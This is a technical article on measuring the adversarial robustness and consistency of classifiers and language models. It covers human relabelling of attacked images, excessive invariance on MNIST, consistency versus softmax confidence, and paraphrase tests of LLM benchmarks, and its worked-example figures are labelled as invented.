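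Evaluators should ask annotators "What does this picture show?" and offer all the classes, plus "none of these" and "cannot tell". If most annotators answer "none of these", the label inherited from the original image no longer fits. "Cannot tell" leaves the true label open, so evaluators should calculate the result twice, once counting the labels of these images as unchanged and once counting them as changed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* treats unclear answers this way.

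The evaluator should mix unperturbed originals in with the attacked images as controls. If the majority's label differs from the dataset's for 2% of the originals, about 2% of the attacked images would probably seem to have changed label even if the attack had no effect. The evaluator can also include a few very easy images to identify people who click at random. Gaziv and colleagues used blue circles and triangles. Reznik and colleagues also checked for answers in under a second, long runs of identical answers and different answers to the same image, and excluded 4 of 64 participants. The evaluator should set the rules for excluding participants before seeing any answers.

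Five annotators per image are enough when the image is clear. If each has an independent 90% chance of recognising it, the majority is right 97% of the time with three annotators and 99% with five. If the chance is only 60%, the figures are 65% and 68%, so a few extra people barely help. An image without a majority label should count as "cannot tell". Beyond five annotators per image, money is better spent on labelling more images, because the precision of the estimated rate of label change depends mainly on the number of images labelled.

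### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to audit the 1,997 successful attacks on the top CIFAR-10 model. The evaluator expects about 30% of the labels to have changed and wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The required sample is

n = 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² = 323 images

The evaluator adds 300 images from unsuccessful attacks and 300 originals as controls. Five annotators judge each image, making 4,615 judgements in total. At 4.5 seconds per judgement, as in the 2019 project, the work takes about six hours. At $12 an hour, the rate Reznik and colleagues paid, it costs about $70 before platform fees.

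The results below are invented. The last column uses the correction formula with the 2% false-positive rate from the controls, on the assumption that the annotators notice every real label change.

| Group | Images in the test | Sample | Label changed | Corrected rate | Estimated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,997 | 323 | 84 (26%) | 24.5% | 489 |
| Unsuccessful attacks | 7,371 | 300 | 12 (4%) | 2.0% | 150 |
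| Originals | – | 300 | 6 (2%) | – | – |

Before the correction, the 95% interval for the successful attacks is 21% to 31%. If the annotators couldn't identify another 13 images and the evaluator counts these as changed, the rate is 30% and the interval is 25% to 35%. An honest evaluator would report the whole range from 21% to 35%.

The evaluator corrects the score by starting with the 7,371 images that the model got right. The evaluator then adds the estimated 489 successful attacks that changed the image's true label, because these no longer count as proven failures, and subtracts the estimated 150 unsuccessful attacks that did so, because the model kept a label that had become wrong. The result is 7,710 images, or 77.1%, compared with the published 73.71%.

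This 77.1% estimates an upper limit on true-label accuracy. The real value may be lower because people have seen only one image from each ball. Keeping all 10,000 images also makes it easier to compare models. If the evaluator removed the images whose labels changed, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, each model would be scored on a different set of images.

The unsuccessful attacks contribute most of the uncertainty, although few of their labels change. The rate is 4%, compared with 2% for the controls, and the margin of error on that difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero. Across 7,371 images, that margin amounts to about 200 images, compared with about 100 for the successful attacks. Checking 1,500 images from unsuccessful attacks and 1,500 controls would reduce the 200 to about 90.

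Even that is too imprecise to rank the top two models on the leaderboard, which are 61 images apart. To rank them, people would have to label every successful attack on both models and a much larger share of the unsuccessful ones.

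## Errors that a consistency score leaves out

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) treat the constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer, as the extreme case of robustness. No perturbation can change its prediction, but the prediction also stays the same when the true label changes.

Low clean accuracy usually reveals a model that gives every input the same answer, but not when one class dominates the test set. If 95% of a hospital's test scans show healthy patients, a model that always answers "healthy" has an inherited-label accuracy of 95% but never detects disease.

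This program makes stable errors on the scans of sick patients. It also shows excessive invariance, because it still answers "healthy" when a perturbation makes a healthy patient's scan show a tumour. The published measures treat these errors differently.

| Measure | Stable error | Excessive invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, flip rate, adversarial frequency | pass | pass |
| Proof of local robustness | pass, unless the test designer leaves out misclassified inputs | pass |
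| Attack success rate among correctly classified inputs | excluded | failed attack |
| Inherited-label accuracy, certified accuracy | failure | pass |
| True-label accuracy | failure | failure |

The labels of the original inputs are enough to find stable errors, where the model makes the same wrong prediction before and after the perturbation, but not excessive invariance, where the perturbation changes the true label and the prediction stays the same. Ordinary attacks rarely find cases of excessive invariance because they search for perturbations that change the prediction.

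Jacobsen and colleagues show how much a search for changed predictions can miss, using a problem with a known labelling rule. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which sphere the point is on. Their classifier computes the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, but it still classifies nearly all test points correctly.

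For a typical inner point, the 490 coordinates have a combined length of 0.99 and the ten unused ones a length of 0.14. If an adversary increases the 0.14 to 0.84, the point moves to the outer sphere, but the classifier still computes 0.99 and labels the point "inner". An attack that must keep the point on the inner sphere can't change the prediction, because the 490 coordinates never have a length above 1 there, so an evaluator who looked only for changed predictions on that sphere would find no failures.

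### Digits that people read differently after a change

The same five researchers carried out both main studies of excessive invariance in image classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended their 2019 work. Both studies use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was then the only image dataset on which models could withstand large perturbations.

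The researchers first needed slightly changed digits that people would read as a different number. One of their programs changes as few pixels as possible. To alter a picture of an 8, it follows these steps:

1. Take every training image of another digit and make rotated, shifted, slanted and resized copies. Rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 6 pixels should leave the digit readable.
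2. Choose the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
3. Group the differing pixels into regions and apply every combination of regions to the 8. Three regions give eight candidates.
4. Use an image generator to score how much each candidate resembles a real digit, and keep the best.

Leaving out unnecessary regions halved the number of changed pixels on average. The images that changed the label differ from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

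A second program can change any number of pixels but limits how much each one changes. It shifts each pixel's brightness towards an image of the new digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in a pixel editor.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the answers for an image were the same new digit.

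| Images | Label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Few pixels changed, by program | 55% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel within 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Every pixel within 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% is probably too high for the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues write that 55 of the 100 images changed label, 34 kept it and 18 had no clear majority, which adds up to 107. The 2019 text gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 changed labels within 0.3, while its table lists 21%. The higher figures may count every image whose most common answer was a new digit, since both papers use that looser rule to choose images for testing the models.

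Even the lower figures show that keeping a perturbation smaller than the gap between classes in a dataset doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. People saw a different digit in 14% to 21% of the images that the program had altered by at most 0.3, although the MNIST training images of different digits that Yang and colleagues compared are at least 0.737 apart.

### How standard and robust models classify the changed digits

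Tramèr and colleagues ran six models on the images whose label had changed and compared the predictions with the new human labels. The undefended model is a ResNet-18, a standard image network. Two models were adversarially trained, one with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel and the other with changes limited to a Euclidean distance of 2. The sparse Fourier defence targets attacks that change few pixels. Theiremaining two models are the defence Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) and Binary-ABS, a version that first turns every pixel black or white.

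The table shows this agreement alongside the models' inherited-label accuracy under ordinary attacks. An asterisk marks images outside the limit that the developers designed the defence for.

| Model | Inherited-label accuracy, within 0.3 | Agreement with new labels, within 0.3 | Inherited-label accuracy, 25 pixels | Agreement with new labels, few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
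| Sparse Fourier defence | 8% | 19%* | 45% | 38% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 43% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |
| Adversarial training, 0.3 per pixel | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56%* |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean limit 2 | 1% | 5%* | 40% | 27%* |

All six models classify 99% of the unaltered digits correctly. The undefended model agrees with people most often on both kinds of altered image. When alterations are limited to 0.3, the two models with the highest accuracy on inherited labels never predict the new label.

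Jacobsen and colleagues explain how this can happen with a classifier that sets every pixel below 0.5 to black and every other pixel to white. Suppose an adversary adds a stroke with a brightness of 0.4 to a picture of a 1, so that people read a 4. The classifier turns those pixels black again before predicting, which restores the original 1. The same step removes most ordinary perturbations, so it accounts for both the high robustness and the excessive invariance.

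The comparison within 0.3 uses very few images, apparently 21, since the percentages fit that total. The undefended model's 33% would then be 7 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 55%. For a model that agrees on none of the 21, the interval is 0% to about 16%. The model with the Euclidean limit is an exception to the table's general pattern, because it has almost no robustness within 0.3 but agrees with people on only 5% of those images.

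The choice of undefended model matters too. In the 2019 study, the undefended model's labels matched people's on 54% of the few-pixel images, a lower share than for ABS or the model with adversarial training at 0.3. They matched on none of the images perturbed within 0.3. Both papers report the same few-pixel figures for the defended models, so the undefended model's clear advantage on those images appeared only when the researchers tested a different undefended model.

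A second experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is better evidence that robust training itself causes the problem. They trained networks with the same architecture and varied only the perturbation limit used in adversarial training, from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits agreed less often with the new labels. Even a network trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more, although its inherited-label accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%. Training with a smaller limit therefore didn't prevent excessive invariance to larger changes.

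They also tested a certified model that other researchers published in 2019. For at least 87% of the MNIST test images, this model is proven to give the dataset's label to every input within a distance of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program altered within that distance, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

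The model's true-label accuracy on those 50 inputs is therefore at most 12%, with a sampling interval of roughly 6% to 24%. The proof of 87% accuracy on inherited labels is still correct.

There are fewer results on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably changed people's answers on CIFAR-10, and another in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain. Those perturbations are three to four times as large as RobustBench's limits for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the MNIST percentages are weak evidence about RobustBench scores.

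### Why no single radius prevents both errors

Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. The first change is nearly imperceptible, and the resulting image is at a Euclidean distance of 24.3 from the original. The second replaces the ball with a strawberry, at a distance of only 23.2. Any radius large enough to include the first image therefore also includes the strawberry, and a model that gives the same label to everything within that radius labels the strawberry "tennis ball". A radius below 23.2 excludes the strawberry but also the nearly identical image, so stability within it doesn't guarantee that the model's label survives the harmless change.

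Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. For an input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives it a different true class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : c(x + Δ) is a class other than c(x) }

A distance is aligned with the true labels around an input x if every input of the same class as x is closer to x than any input of another class. If it isn't aligned, some input of the same class lies further from x than ε*(x), the distance to the nearest input of another class. Training the model to keep its prediction stable up to ε*(x) or less doesn't cover that input, so the prediction may change there although the label is the same. Training for stability beyond ε*(x) covers a point with a different label, where keeping the correct prediction for x is an error.

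A fully aligned distance would remedy these errors, but finding one is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a distance, a program could store one example of each class and assign each new input to the class of the nearest example. It would always be right because the nearest example would always come from the correct class. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two inputs as 0 if their classes match and 1 if they don't.

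Requiring stability within a fixed radius can't rule out both errors, but a model can still avoid both, as a perfect classifier does. A model might classify the harmless tennis ball correctly for reasons unrelated to the radius, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the trade-off in real models.

Excessive invariance doesn't always lower ordinary accuracy, so evaluators may not notice it. Tramèr and colleagues construct a problem that shows this. The true label is the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is +1 or −1 and, in the dataset, happens to match the label 99% of the time. An adversary may change each feature by up to 0.99, which is enough to reverse the sign of the first feature, and so the true label, but not the sign of the second.

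A model that uses only the second feature therefore has an inherited-label accuracy of about 99%, and the adversary can make it wrong on every input. MNIST seems to contain such features. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit in the dataset is an 8, though an 8 drawn with a thin stroke is still an 8 despite having fewer bright pixels.

### Training on digits with changed labels

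In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tested whether training can reduce both errors. They made 500 altered digits with the program from the 2020 study, had ten people label them, and added them to the training data of a small MNIST network. They evaluated the network on digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

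| Training | Clean accuracy | Inherited-label accuracy under attack | Agreement on hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, followed by altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and altered digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Compared with adversarial training, training on both kinds of image together lowered inherited-label accuracy by about 10 points and raised agreement on the hand-altered digits by about 13 points. Rauter and colleagues calculate that the combined training gives the highest overall accuracy if between 43% and 90% of the attacked images have a changed label, with adversarial training better below that range and ordinary training better above it.

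When Rauter and colleagues trained the adversarially trained network on altered digits using the starting images' labels instead of the human labels, its agreement on the hand-altered digits fell to 28.0%. Training with the starting images' labels rewards the network for giving the same answer after the digit has changed.

These results make the trade-off look less severe, but they cover one small network on one easy dataset. The test of agreement used only 100 digits, so the gain of 13 points is no larger than the margin of error for two independent samples of that size. The results also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds the network reached 87% under attack and 76% agreement, which was better than at the end, but an evaluator who picks the best round from the test results will overestimate the method. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a different remedy, adding rotated and shifted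 digits to adversarial training. This increased agreement with people, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended one.

### Whether stable predictions are more often correct

A consistency score could be useful despite these errors if stable predictions were usually right and unstable ones usually wrong. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compares consistency with softmax confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction. Softmax confidence takes less compute because it requires running the model only once.

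One consistency score uses six mild changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, weak noise, a weak blur and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two numbers, the share of the six changes that leave the prediction the same and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six predictions stay the same and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

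The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures how well a score finds errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The table gives the average AUROCs for unattacked images. In the "frozen" networks, only the last layer was trained on the new task.

| Models | Evaluations | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, consistency score |
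|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (CNNs) | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-10 networks with full training | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Mixed set of 13 models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

Consistency was worse than confidence at detecting errors in all five groups, totaling 201 evaluations. For the frozen CNNs, the difference was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and consistency took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The share of unchanged predictions, the measure closest to consistency as defined here, scored only 0.700 on its own. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, it scored 0.508, no better than chance, so it would not help an evaluator find confident mistakes.

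Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest of the model's class scores. If a perturbation changes the prediction, then

margin ≤ √2 · (length of the change in the class scores)

Suppose a model scores an image 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", so the margin is 2. The smallest change to the scores that closes this margin lowers "cat" by 1 and raises "dog" by 1. This change has a Euclidean length of √2, which is the margin divided by √2. Predictions with small margins are therefore the easiest to change, and the evaluator can measure the margin without perturbing the image.

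Consistency could still help identify errors if wrong predictions moved further than correct ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins and found almost no such difference, with an AUROC of 0.515. The perturbed copies do contain some useful information. On the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the confidence of the average prediction over flipped and slightly shifted copies reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. But this method doesn't count how often the predictions agree.

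Consistency is more useful when an attack has raised the model's confidence in a wrong class, because blurring or compressing the attacked image partly undoes the attack and often changes the prediction again. Kalita and Singh attacked the 14 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks and measured how well each score separates attacked images from clean ones. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, consistency had an AUROC of 0.83 and confidence had 0.37. At 8/255, consistency fell to 0.73 and confidence to 0.02. The confidence values are below 0.5 because attacked images usually had higher confidence than clean ones.

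These figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about the consistency check. On four of the networks, Kalita and Singh also ran an attack that looks for wrong predictions that stay the same under the six changes. When the attack put a strong emphasis on stability, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but at 8/255 only 9% of the attacks still changed the prediction. With a weaker emphasis, 86% succeeded and the AUROC for detecting them was 0.67, compared with 0.76 for the plain attack. An attacker can therefore weaken the check considerably and still succeed most of the time. Kalita and Singh didn't try stronger attacks of this kind.

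A vision-language model labelled 360 changed images and 60 unchanged ones from three of the four datasets and gave every image its original class. This is reassuring evidence that the six changes, which are mild, preserve the label. However, the check used only one model and left out the medical images, and nobody confirmed by eye that the labels were preserved.

### Stable errors on retinal scans

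The medical images come from OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans labeled as healthy or as showing one of three diseases. A frozen ResNet-18 classified 62.9% of the test scans correctly, but 91.3% of its predictions stayed the same under the average perturbation. These figures understate how little the errors changed, because accuracy and stability are averages over different things.

The 2-degree rotation changed none of these 28-by-28-pixel scans, so the prediction always stayed the same. Without that rotation, stability is about 89.6%, so about 10.4% of predictions changed. The model misclassified 37.1% of the scans. Even if every change had happened on a misclassified scan, the wrong predictions would still have stayed the same 72% of the time.

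Class imbalance in the training data is part of the explanation. Healthy scans make up 47.2% of the training data and scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, only 8.0%, while the test set has equal numbers of all four classes. The model learned to predict the common classes and classified only 12% of the drusen scans correctly. Its wrong predictions for these scans were as stable as its other predictions. It behaves a little like the constant classifier, but with a few frequent answers instead of one.

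Kalita and Singh tested this explanation by adjusting the class scores to account for the test set's equal class frequencies. Across all their OCTMNIST models, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%, and the gap between accuracy and consistency shrank by about 40%. They also deliberately produced the same error by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training data. A model trained on the remaining data recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet 82% of its predictions for these pictures stayed the same under perturbation.

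The remaining 60% of the gap on the retinal scans has no confirmed cause. Training the whole network on the scans raised accuracy to about 74% but left many stable errors. An evaluator can find this problem by calculating accuracy separately for each class, which requires labels for the original scans but not the perturbed ones.

### A rule that ignores the content of a file

A method can also be stable because it never uses the part of the input that the evaluator perturbs. *ACTS A multi-tier benchmark evaluating LLM cipher identification under controlled blind conditions* (Ibrahim and Salama, 2026) tests programs that identify which of seven encryption methods produced a file. It compares a Random Forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with a rule based on file size. For example, the rule assigns a file to the AES family if its size in bytes is a multiple of 16, and to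 the DES family if its size is a multiple of 8 but not of 16. Ibrahim and Salama wrote the rule to imitate answers that language models gave in a pilot test, so its results are not those of a live model.

| Result on 700 files | Size rule | Random Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged files | 44.4% to 51.4% | 61.6% |
| Predictions changed by altering 1 random byte | 0% | 4.3% |
| Predictions changed by altering 10 random bytes | 0% | 8.6% |
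| Predictions changed by adding 16 zero bytes at the start | 0% | 76.1% |
| Predictions changed by manipulating the file size | 100% | 100% |

A rule that checks only whether a file's size is a multiple of 16 gives the same answer after bytes are altered or 16 bytes are added, because neither change affects whether the size is a multiple of 16. Its flip rate is therefore 0%, but this doesn't show whether it identifies the encryption method correctly. The rule is wrong on about half the files, both before and after the perturbation.

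Padding should change the rule's answer for one kind of file. The rule is supposed to recognise the encryption method ML-KEM-768 by its fixed size of 1,088 bytes, which becomes 1,104 after padding. The reported 0% is possible only if the rule never labelled these files ML-KEM-768, even before padding. A program that checks for multiples of 16 first would label them AES both before and after padding, since 1,088 and 1,104 are both multiples of 16.

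The Random Forest is more accurate than the size rule on unchanged files, but the size rule is more accurate if an adversary can add 16 bytes at the start. That padding changes the Random Forest's prediction on 76.1% of the files, so its inherited-label accuracy is at most 23.9%, while the size rule's stays at 44% to 51%. The size rule is therefore the better choice for someone who expects padded files. The Random Forest is better for someone who expects a few damaged bytes, because its prediction changes on fewer than 9% of such files.

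## Rewritten texts and language models

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a photograph usually shows the same object after every colour value has moved by a few levels. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". Programs often compare texts by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how close the lists are. These sentences can get a high similarity score, although a doctor would treat the patients differently.

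Evaluators usually measure the size of a change to a text by counting the altered words, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from a review can reverse its meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word. A limit on altered words that is high enough to allow the paraphrase therefore also allows the deletion.

The number of perturbed inputs is a smaller problem for text than for images. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each word has 10 possible replacements, and the adversary may replace up to two words. There are then 1 + 200 + 19,000 = 19,201 versions, which one person could read in about 27 hours at five seconds each. But replacing words may change the correct label, so nobody can assume that a version has kept its label without reading it.

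### Nine word-based attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had people read film and service reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The attacks aimed to make a classifier mistake a positive review for a negative one or the reverse, and they produced 25,283 successful examples across three datasets. About half of the 378 participants came through the recruitment platform Prolific, and the rest came through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels.

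Each participant read five attacked reviews and five originals in random order and marked each as positive or negative. Nobody saw two versions of the same review in this part of the study. Participants' labels matched the dataset's for 88.78% of the originals but only 71.86% of the attacked reviews.

The remaining 28.14% overstates how often the sentiment changed, because people also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the originals. The correction formula from the CIFAR-10 audit example applies here. If people recognise a reversed sentiment as reliably as an original one, the true-positive rate is 88.78% and the false-positive rate is 11.22%, so the estimated share of reversed reviews is (28.14 − 11.22)/(88.78 − 11.22), or about 22%. The last column of the table gives this estimate for each attack.

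| Attack | Readers chose the dataset's label | Estimated share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 43% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 33% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 23% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 6% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2% |

The participants had no "cannot tell" option, so the same answers could also come from reviews that had become unclear. If readers guessed at random on the unclear reviews, the share of such reviews would be twice the figure in the last column, or 86% for BAE. The results for FGA, TextFooler, Kuleshov and IGA don't differ significantly from those for the originals. Participants made only about 200 judgements per attack, so the raw percentages have margins of error of 5 to 7 points.

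BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack use a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. In "the food was ___", both "delicious" and "awful" fit, so these attacks can replace one with the other, which probably explains some of the reversals. It can't explain all of them, because PSO doesn't use a masked language model and many of its rewritten texts also no longer had their original label.

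With only two classes, a changed prediction on a reversed review is correct. If an evaluator reports 1,000 successful BAE attacks and 43% of the reviews have reversed, about 430 of the reported failures are correct predictions. For IGA, about 20 would be. An attack success rate on text therefore depends heavily on which attack the evaluator used, for reasons unrelated to the model. Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced their sample across different numbers of changed words, so the share of reversed reviews in an attack's ordinary output may differ.

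The questionnaire also told participants that a program had replaced words in some texts, and they marked 60.3% of the attacked reviews as computer-altered. As in the CIFAR-10 audit, this knowledge may have made the labels look better preserved than they were.

Another way to deal with lost labels is to remove the affected texts before testing any model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this for AdvGLUE, the benchmark described in *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language tasks, filtered the results automatically and had people check them. Around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators as well. This is far above the 22% estimated for the reviews, but it covers other tasks and attacks and includes texts that merely confused people. Filtering makes the inherited labels of the remaining texts more reliable,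 but it discards the texts whose labels changed, so the benchmark can't detect excessive invariance.

### How a paraphrase test works

Language models answer open questions, so evaluators often rewrite the whole question instead of single words. A typical test has four steps:

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of each question.
2. Other models, people or both check that each paraphrase asks the same thing.
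3. The evaluator runs the tested model on every wording, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording can change the answer.
4. The evaluator compares the answers with each other to measure agreement, and with the reference answer to measure correctness.

The second step often uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The check has to run in both directions. "The patient has a fever" follows from "The patient has had a fever for three days", but the longer sentence doesn't follow from the shorter one. If the longer sentence were rewritten as the shorter one, checking only whether the rewrite follows from the original would miss the loss of "for three days".

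Agreement and correctness need separate scores because training can raise one without the other. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained language models without labels to give the answer that most wordings of a question already produced, which is a good target only where that answer is usually right. Across 11 datasets, agreement rose by an average of 11.62 points and F1, a measure of correctness, by 8.94, though F1 didn't improve on two of them. The paper also cites a finding that an earlier training method made models more consistent but less accurate.

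### Small models that repeat the same answer

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the four answer options stayed in the same order. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on about 70% to 85% of the questions.

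Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency had a correlation of −0.51, so the less accurate models tended to be more consistent. Among larger models, the correlation was +0.79. So an evaluator who knows only that a model is consistent can't tell whether it is accurate.

The small models may show this pattern because they all always picked the same option, like the classifier that answers "cat" to every picture. Six of them, from several developers, have nearly identical scores: 22% on one benchmark, 25% on the next, then 23% and 27%. Random guessing would also give about 25%, but it wouldn't give different models the same score on every benchmark, whereas always picking the same option would. The prompt may have encouraged this, because its example of a valid answer is "1".

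Most models were less accurate on the paraphrases than on the original questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained on older benchmarks and memorized the original wording. But paraphrasing may also have changed the meaning of some questions, and the researchers leave manual checks to future work.

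Its main evidence that the paraphrases kept the original meaning is that the number of different answers rose steadily as more paraphrases were added. That number can't fall when a paraphrase is added, whether or not it keeps the meaning, so the rise is not evidence that the meaning was preserved. Another concern is that the instructions asked GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". The HellaSwag benchmark tests whether a model can choose the best continuation of a text. If GPT-4o mini had already added a different continuation, the listed answer might no longer fit.

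### Right on any wording and right on all

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more carefully. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers dropped any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and an inference model checked the equivalence in both directions. The study covers 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on two benchmarks of factual questions and two of mathematics.

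The study reports the share of questions that each model answered correctly in at least one wording and the share it answered correctly in every wording. The table gives some results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. "With reasoning" means that the model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Original wording | Right on any wording | Right on all wordings |
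|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 35.7% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

"Right on all" is inherited-label accuracy with the tested wordings as the perturbation ball. Users will also phrase the question in other ways, so this accuracy is an upper bound on how often the model would be right under every equivalent wording.

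Both scores depend on how many wordings the evaluator tries. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would answer every wording correctly for 59% of questions when given five wordings of each, and for 39% when given nine. Scores from studies that use different numbers of paraphrases are therefore not comparable.

Faghih and colleagues interpret "right on any" as knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve. They argue that a model is unlikely to guess a free-form answer by chance. The interpretation would fail for multiple-choice questions, because with four options and six wordings, random guessing would be right at least once on 82% of questions.

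Even with free-form answers, a user can't tell which wording produced the correct one. The researchers tried to use the hidden knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. On the factual benchmark SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but this is a bad result for anyone who would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

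Most changes in a model's answers between wordings do not show up in its average accuracy. Qwen-3 1.7B answered 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in the original wording, and its most common answer across the paraphrases was also correct for 16.9%. Yet the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions. The reported rates imply that 22 of the 385 questions went from right to wrong or unanswered, while 22 others became right. On about 45 more, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

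The measured agreement also depends on what counts as the same answer. If the evaluator records only "correct" or "incorrect", two different wrong numbers count as agreement. Scored this way on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, LLaMA-3 8B gives its most common result for 91.7% of a question's wordings on average. The figure drops to 60.0% when every number counts as a separate answer, because the model often gives different wrong answers to different wordings of the same question.

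Five people compared about 1,250 pairs of questions. Their judgements matched the automatic checks in 92.4% of cases for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 98.0% for TruthfulQA. Even with this much agreement, a single bad paraphrase can make a model fail the "right on all" test. GSM8K questions had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If the 7.6% of GSM8K cases where they disagreed were all bad paraphrases that the checks had accepted, and these were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one. Many of these paraphrases would change the question too slightly to affect the answer, but some of the recorded failures could be correct answers to a changed question.

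Bad paraphrases may account for up to half of the instability measured in a strong model, but they hardly matter for a weak one. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to accept every GSM8K paraphrase, agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. With this stricter check, the share of questions on which the majority result differed from the original one fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1, but stayed at about 18% for the small model Qwen-3 0.6B.

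The study gives two values for how often GPT-4.1 is right on every wording of a GSM8K question, 70.0% and 87.2%. The lower value fits the study's other figures better. The model was right on at least one wording for 96.5% of questions, and the disagreement rates listed next to the 70.0% imply that it was right on some wordings and wrong on others for 26.5%. Subtracting 26.5% from 96.5% leaves exactly 70.0%.

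### Rewording medical questions

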